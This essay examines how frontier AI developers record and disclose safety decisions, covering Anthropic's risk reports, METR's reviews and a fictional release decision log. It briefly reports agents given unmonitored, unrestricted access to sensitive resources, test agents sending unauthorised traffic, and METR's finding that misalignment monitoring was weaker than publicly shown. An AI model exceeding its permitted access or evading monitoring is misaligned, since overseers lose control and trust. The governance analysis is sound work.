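After its first year under the policy, Anthropic publicly reported four ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required. Some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts. Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy specified.

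The third shortfall mattered most, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic said an internal report had disclosed the limitations, so the company had been more candid internally than in public until then.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the extra days had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. The explanation is reasonable, but the same company found the breaches, assessed their risk and then changed the rule. Even so, it disclosed specific failures that outsiders can compare with its later conduct.

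Anthropic also keeps a useful archive of its old roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of a February 2026 goal to build an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological-weapons filters. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence" of meeting it, and finished in October. Having its confidence level published beforehand makes it harder to misremember how difficult the goal looked at the time.

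### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions. Staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

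OpenAI also commits to documenting the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If the group had recommended repeating the biological test and the chief executive had released the model anyway, the file would show that the advice and the decision came from different people. However, the framework does not clearly require him to record why he rejected the advice, which is what a later reader would most want to know.

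Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body must accept the safety case before the company releases the model. For some abilities related to AI research, the same requirement applies to large-scale internal use.

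That framework is less clear about who decides. The previous version, from February 2025, listed three internal councils joined by "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which would handle a particular model. It is also uncertain whether the Friday case would reach any of them, because that depends on whether staff treat an inconclusive score as a warning.

### A missing survey answer

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. An outsider with only the published summary would have had little chance of noticing this.

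METR also criticized the survey's sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

A company can be right about a release and still keep a poor record of its reasons. Anyone judging the February decision should ignore the later evidence, because the executives did not have it. METR made this easier by publishing its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and by advising readers to use the original.

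### Two versions of the August report

The second report covers models up to 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists the main changes in the 186-page report. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so an earlier rating had relied partly on incomplete screening.

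The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, most with a stated likelihood, so a critic can identify the step that fails. Anthropic also disclosed several of its own lapses. Mowshowitz's summary of the report includes one case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and another in which the company trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour.

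The section on AI research is the best example of a gap between public and private wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

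In Anthropic's defence, its public statement matched its central estimate, and a cautious company might reasonably decline to announce reaching a threshold it had probably not reached. But a reader who saw only "not yet" would not have learned how close the estimate was or that the company thought it might already be wrong. The exact figure might have helped a competitor, but it is hard to see how the admission of doubt could have.

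### What METR could see and publish

METR's three reviews in 2026 gave it different levels of access and different rights to publish.

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on AI research in the February report | The report and some additional private material | Not stated in the executive summary | No specific redactions that it asked METR to comment on |
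| October, on misalignment in the August report | The internal version of the report only | Anything; it could also veto publication | Nothing |
| November, on how much AI was speeding up research | Extensive internal data, the private August report and interviews with about 15 staff | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because its safeguards or training had worked. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After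 seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Like the May review, this one accepted Anthropic's rating but not the argument for it. The reason for a rating matters in a release record because a rating based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. The record should therefore state which fact made the risk acceptable, so the next committee can check whether it is still true.

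For the November assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

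Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but removed most of the best evidence for them, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review with the deepest access thus gave the public the least of the evidence its reviewers had relied on. This may be unavoidable, since Anthropic would probably have shown METR less if it had expected METR to publish everything.

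### What a redaction log leaves out

METR publishes something similar to a redaction log, which lists what a company removed from a document and why, with its assessments. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the November assessment and whether any findings depended on the missing parts. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can tell from this that more evidence exists, that METR considered it important and that Anthropic gave a commercial reason for withholding it.

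The reader still can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

A redaction log also doesn't cover evidence that was never in the document, so it can be empty even when almost all of a report's evidence is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report contained no specific redactions to comment on. The report still relied heavily on private evidence that Anthropic had summarized, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not consider whether leaving out that material was appropriate.

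Rewording is even harder to detect. A black bar shows that something is missing, but "not yet by a factor of 2" reads as a complete statement. A developer could solve this by listing every passage where the private version is more uncertain than the public one, even if it can't publish the passage. An outside reviewer with both texts could check the list in a day or two. METR did a simpler version of this check in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

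Anthropic may still have to disclose evidence it redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. An opponent in a lawsuit could also seek it in discovery.

### From "not yet" to "met"

The threshold in the current policy has two parts, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other resources. An earlier revision, in April, clarified that the doubling refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

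Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the last of them.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speed-up is at least 1.5 times |
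| Early November | First amended S-1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Progress is about twice as fast, and the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended S-1 | Anthropic has met the threshold |

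Zinner thinks the last two statements can both be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic said it based its determination on its general pace of improvement and the models it expects to build, not on how its current models performed. The policy allows a determination based on expected acceleration alone.

It leaves open when Anthropic first expected to cross the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could reply that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the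 method, and that the evidence became clearer during the autumn.

The public documents don't answer this question, because they contain conclusions on six dates but not the discussions between them. An internal decision record would show who compared the evidence with the threshold in August, who thought the company should already declare it crossed, and what changed by 10 November. If the change was a new forecast, the record would include it and its date. Without such a record, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind because of new evidence, METR's assessment or its lawyers' advice about the share sale.

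### Safety statements in an offering document

An S-1 has legal consequences that a risk report does not. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep its statements from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

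The company is liable to investors even for an innocent mistake, but directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. By comparison, California's SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The test applies to the text as it stands when the registration statement takes effect. The cover of Anthropic's October filing warns that its information is incomplete and may change. But each amendment stays on the public file, so anyone can see the change from "may imminently meet" to a determination that the company had met the threshold.

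Whether a threshold has been met is partly a matter of opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how section 11 treats opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later sued it over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

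In the Court's example, a company's junior lawyer doubted that a practice was legal while six senior colleagues approved it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubt would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right. The same would probably be true of leaving out a single tester's objection to the Friday release. But if the company told investors that it believed the model was below its threshold when the testing team could not say that it was, the omission would be much more serious. The decision record would help a court distinguish these cases.

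Anthropic's determination also concerns the future. A US statute protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover those made in initial public offerings. Specific warnings can still help a company under older case law, so its lawyers have a reason to add caveats. Investors may therefore get a more candid list of risks but a less definite account of what the company thinks.

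Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its risk reports and system cards could also lead to lawsuits, even if it never copies them into a filing. Under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, investors would have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. If a private version of a report expressed more doubt than the public one, it would be obvious evidence for them to request. A public company also has many more shareholders who could demand to inspect its minutes.

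But securities law protects investors against losses, and some safety statements could mislead the public without costing investors anything. Mowshowitz's article on the S-1 describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If the company understated how fast its AI was improving AI, its shares might rise when the truth came out, and buyers would have no loss to claim. A section 11 claim would be much stronger if the company had understated a danger that later led to lawsuits or a ban on its main product.

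Their defence gives directors a reason to keep decision records. To prove that they investigated reasonably before the offering, they would need to show what they asked about the threshold, what evidence they received, and why they accepted the answer. A published risk report would not be enough, because it contains the company's conclusion but not the directors' questions.

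## A record for one release decision, worked through

No law prescribes a form for the decision records that would help directors in such a lawsuit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a complete safety framework for a hypothetical developer, is a useful precedent. The record below is a similar example for the Friday decision. The developer (Quillmere), its model (Quillmere 4), and all the dates, roles and numbers are fictional.

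Quillmere tested whether its model could help a novice make progress towards a biological weapon. It gave 60 volunteers with no laboratory training a harmless task that resembles part of the work. Half used the model and half used only an internet search. The model's users completed 33% of the steps correctly and the others 20%, a gain of 13 percentage points with a margin of error of 9 points either way. The company's threshold was a gain of 15 points.

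### The decision log

| Field | Entry signed on Friday 5 June 2026 at 16:30 |
|---|---|
| Question and deadline | Should Quillmere 4 go on public release at 17:00 today? The company chose the date and can move it. |
| Options | A: release with normal monitoring. B: release with tighter monitoring and repeat the test afterwards. C: wait until 19 June for the repeat. D: release with biology answers switched off for unverified accounts. |
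| Evidence | Model build 4.0.2; novice test finished on 3 June; gain of 13 points. Full report in the evidence file. |
| Threshold | 15 points, fixed in the test plan of 4 May, before anyone saw a score. The plan has no rule for an inconclusive result. |
| Uncertainty | The true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 22 points. A repeat might not settle it. |
| Objections | Two members of the testing team asked on 4 June to wait for the repeat, because they think the model may be over the threshold. |
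| Decision and reasons | B. The best estimate is below the threshold and staff can watch for misuse. C might not give a clear answer, and a competitor launches next week. D would also block medical and research customers. |
| Decider | The chief executive. The head of safety advised B. |
| Who could overrule | The board's safety committee. Its chair received the draft at 16:00 and did not ask for a delay. |
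| Legal advice | Taken on 4 June about compliance with the safety framework. |
| Conditions | An analyst reviews flagged biology conversations daily. The testing team finishes the repeat by 19 June. |
| Reopen if | The best estimate reaches 15 points; a reviewer confirms that the model gave a user dangerous help; or the model or its filters change. Review on 4 September in any case. |
| Later outcome | Blank on 5 June. |

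The uncertainty entry depends on how much a repeat test would have narrowed the margin of error. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of volunteers, so testing another 60 people would have cut it from 9 points to about 6. The repeat would have settled the question only if the combined gain had come out below 9 points or above 21. Without this entry, someone reading the log years later might assume that two more weeks would have produced a clear answer. The testers could still argue that a company should hold back a model it can't show is below the threshold.

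The options entry shows a weak point in the chief executive's reasoning. She is what safety engineers call the risk owner, the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a risk owner may stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Option D would have inconvenienced some customers for two weeks, so she would struggle to justify rejecting it by that standard.

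The log names one decider because a committee can leave nobody answerable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a record made before each consequential decision should cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, but their list closely matches the questions that went unanswered about GPT-4 Turbo.

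Outsiders often can't tell who at a developer could overrule a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Rules for deciding whether to go ahead were among the stronger areas, with ten companies earning at least half marks. But the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. The median overall score was 18%, while a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover only published promises, so a company may be better organised than its framework suggests.

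Quillmere could reuse much of the log in Europe. The EU Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a signatory to describe to the AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Code also presumes that a company has allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Quillmere's head of safety meets that condition, but its chief executive, who accepted the risk, is also responsible for the launch. The Code expects executives who run the business to own its risks, so the independent adviser matters more.

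### Three layers with different rules

The log is short enough for a director to read before the launch. It points to an evidence file that a specialist can use to check the result, and it is separate from the notes of what people said while deciding.

| | Decision log | Evidence file | Deliberation notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The entry above and its amendments | Test plan, model version, raw answers, failed runs, analysis, written objections | Arguments and half-formed ideas from the meeting |
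| Author | The release committee's secretary; the decider signs | The lead tester, with automatic logs | The secretary |
| Readers | Board, release staff, auditors, regulators on request | Testers, auditors and outside reviewers, in a secure room | People at the meeting and one outside reviewer |
| Keep for | Ten years after release or five after withdrawal, whichever is later | The same | One year; any transcript, two weeks |
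| Under a legal hold | Keep every version and continue to add dated entries | Keep everything, including contractors' copies | Stop deletion at once, transcript included |
| Legal advice | Date and subject only | None | On a separate page that the company may be able to withhold |

The retention periods for the log and the evidence file combine the EU Code's ten years for evaluations with the five years after deployment that Illinois requires for audit reports. A year is long enough for an annual outside auditor to read the deliberation notes. After that, the company loses little by deleting them, provided the secretary has put every written objection in the evidence file. The tester's original chat message belongs in that file because a summary might soften her warning.

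An opponent could obtain all three layers in discovery, apart from any legal advice that passed the privilege tests. The layers control who reads what outside litigation and how much speculative discussion the company keeps. They also prevent a disagreement over one legal question from delaying access to the test results.

The secretary should let the objecting testers correct the draft log before the chief executive signs it. The log identifies them only as members of the testing team, and their names are in the evidence file. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that an independent supervisor should see the challengers' names but the public should not, to protect junior staff. In a small team, colleagues will guess who objected, so the company still needs to prevent retaliation.

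They also want the company to publish a summary stating that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Quillmere could add this to its system card in four lines. Admitting that testers objected might attract a lawsuit, but an opponent would probably find the objection in discovery, and customers would learn something most system cards leave out.

### Correcting the record without erasing it

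On the Tuesday after the release, the lead tester finds a mistake. Two volunteers' sessions with the model had crashed, and the software had scored them as zero, although the test plan said to leave crashed sessions out. Without the two zeros, the gain is 15 points. The log software locks the original entry and adds new ones below it.

| Version | Date and author | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 June, secretary; signed by the chief executive | Gain of 13 points. Option B. |
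| 2 | 9 June, lead tester | Correction: the gain was 15 points, margin 9, after removing two crashed sessions. Nobody at the 5 June meeting knew this. The first condition for reopening applies. |
| 3 | 9 June, secretary; signed by the chief executive | Decision reopened. Biology answers switched off for unverified accounts from 18:00 (option D). |
| 4 | 19 June, lead tester | Repeat finished. Across 118 people the gain is 11 points, margin 6. Still inconclusive. Restriction stays. |
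| 5 | 4 September, secretary; signed by the chief executive | No confirmed case of dangerous help. Restriction stays. Next review on 4 December. |

If someone had replaced 13 with 15 in the first entry, the chief executive would appear to have released a model that she knew had reached the threshold. If the tester had left the mistake uncorrected, the next release committee would have relied on a false score. The EU Code requires a similar method for the reports that signatories send to the AI Office. Each update must include a version number, the date and a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. The company must give the Office access within five business days of approving an update.

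The September entry does not prove that the June decision was right, since staff may have missed a dangerous conversation or the company may have been lucky. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a reviewer should judge the process by whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. They compare judging by outcomes to rating surgeons by death rates, which rewards those who refuse the sickest patients. By their test, Quillmere did fairly well in June, except that the log contains no direct reply to the testers. The chief executive gave reasons for rejecting delay but did not say why she thought the testers were wrong about the risk. A better form would include a separate field for the answer to each objection.

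### A change in the board's powers

Quillmere can use the same fields for a decision about its structure. Suppose that on 9 July an investor offers $2 billion on condition that the board's safety committee can no longer stop a release, only delay it for 30 days. The directors consider accepting, refusing, or giving the veto to an outside trustee instead. Their evidence is the investor's written terms, a cash forecast and a list of every release the committee has stopped or delayed.

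Five of the seven directors vote to accept. Two object that staff joined the company on the understanding that the committee could stop a dangerous model. The log records the majority's answer that Quillmere would run out of money in ten months. It also records that shareholders could have overruled the board, and that the directors will reconsider within two years, or sooner if management releases a model after the committee's delay has expired.

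This entry needs three fields that the release log doesn't have. The first covers personal interests, such as which directors own shares that the investment would make more valuable. The second lists earlier promises about the veto and the documents that contain them. The third gives the date when the company told staff, donors, investors and any attorney general with authority over the change. OpenAI's founders and their lawyers were still disputing facts of this kind years later. Quillmere should keep the log and its evidence for the life of the company. Board minutes can serve as the deliberation notes if they summarise the arguments.

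The change would also affect later release logs. On 5 June the chair of the safety committee could have stopped Quillmere 4. After the vote, whoever filled in "who could overrule" would have to write that she could only postpone a release.

### Decisions made before launch day

By launch day, many earlier choices have narrowed what the executives can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues want records of these choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the recent work on safety cases for frontier AI for the same reason. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop a safety case, the argument that a system is acceptably safe, from the start of design until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and that a test flight without a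 crash would not be enough to show that an aircraft is safe.

They suggest that AI developers borrow the hazard log, a running list of dangers and the action each one needs. In April, Quillmere's log might have had a line for "model helps a novice with a biological weapon", listing an owner, the planned filters, the remaining tests and the date of the next check. The line would have had no action for inconclusive results, so the team would have noticed well before June that its plan lacked a rule for them. The hazard log stays open from one model to the next, unlike a decision log, which begins when somebody has to make a choice.

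Internal use of a model also needs an entry. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that far less is known about how developers decide to use models internally than about public releases. Staff often get the most advanced systems first. If Quillmere's engineers had been using the new model to write code since April, a log that began in June would have missed the company's first deployment decision. A short entry could cover that decision by stating who gained access, what the model could do without approval and when someone would check.

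Ziosi and colleagues also question how far safety cases can justify a release. The method suits mature systems whose dangers engineers can list, and it cannot rule out unknown risks. A well-argued case could therefore give executives false confidence. The decision log reduces this problem a little because it includes the uncertainty and the conditions for reopening the decision, but it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

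### Did the chief executive understand the evidence?

The chief executive's signature on the log shows that she accepted the risk, but not that she knew what a margin of 9 points meant. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that deciders write a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why the company framed the choice as it did. The decider should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and say what would have to be revised.

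Deciders may rely on someone else's expertise if they explain why they trust it. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. Quillmere's chief executive could rely on the lead tester to understand the software that scored the answers. But she could not sign without understanding why the score was inconclusive, because her choice depended on it.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that using it led them to improve the decision and the safety argument. They designed tests of a decider's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that the statements separate executives who understand from those who have been well briefed.

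Four subjects and five abilities make 20 things to demonstrate, which is too many to get through on a Friday afternoon, but a shorter version would still be useful. Before signing, the chief executive could explain to the testers, in her own words and without an AI system's help, why the result was unclear and what would change her mind. The secretary would add the explanation to the log.

### Paying companies to keep better records

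*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a federal body certify AI developers that document their safety work, including the risks they trade off and why. Certified companies' liability after an accident would be limited. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after a radiological accident.

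They also argue that voluntary standards already have legal force. In a 1932 case, an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. Courts can therefore ask what was reasonable as well as what was usual, and they may look to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Its suggestions include a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan breaches its duty of care. That goes too far. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, a standard is evidence of reasonable care, which a court can reject. This weaker claim is sound, and it applies to Quillmere, whose test plan had no rule for an unclear result.

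A liability cap would give developers a reason to write more, whereas the state laws' penalties for breaking published promises encourage them to promise less. But the cap would also limit what victims could recover, and as Kierans and colleagues concede about nuclear power, a cap does not limit the harm itself. It would be hard to justify unless the certifier read actual decision logs and tested whether they were accurate, rather than only checking that the documents existed.

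### What the record costs

The most obvious drawback of keeping a record is the time it takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that surgeons, pilots and auditors all sign for their decisions, and claim without measurements that this slows none of them down. Kierans and colleagues accept that documentation may slow early development, but argue that aviation's rules made up for it by reducing uncertainty. Neither argument establishes how much time a log would take an AI developer. The Quillmere entry fits on a page, and the secretary could probably write it within an hour or two if the testers had already filed the evidence. If they hadn't, assembling it might take days, but the company would learn that it had been about to release a model on unorganised evidence.

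Delays can also build up unnoticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean unfinished checks on one model that a company carries into the next. In their example, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's test agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Quillmere's repeat test was a debt of this kind on 5 June, and it had a date in the log. The company should not start training a successor on the assumption that the result will be favourable.

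Like the raw test answers, the log can be dangerous if it leaks, because it describes a gap in the company's defences. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that outsiders can also use a published list of who can stop a release to work out whom to pressure. Quillmere should therefore keep raw answers out of the log and record each reviewer's visit to the secure room. Under the EU Code, signatories should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test in their report to the AI Office, which they can provide through a secure channel.

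Filling in a form can also replace thinking. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what a company has already decided. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. A developer could similarly write "no objections" 40 times in a row. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative than the number of stops. A count of zero over two years would give the board reason to ask whether staff felt able to object. Management should not receive a target for this count, or people will start recording trivial objections so they can accept them.

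AI systems make box-ticking easier. They could write the test summary, the objections and the reasons for release in a few minutes, and everyone involved might approve a file that nobody had read. Barrett and colleagues warn that such documents can look coherent without anyone understanding the case. They suggest giving a decision-maker a plausible but flawed automated analysis to see whether she catches the error. Quillmere could occasionally do this with an old release. It could also let software fill in the model version, dates and test scores, but the testers should write their own objections, and the chief executive should write her own reasons for overruling them.
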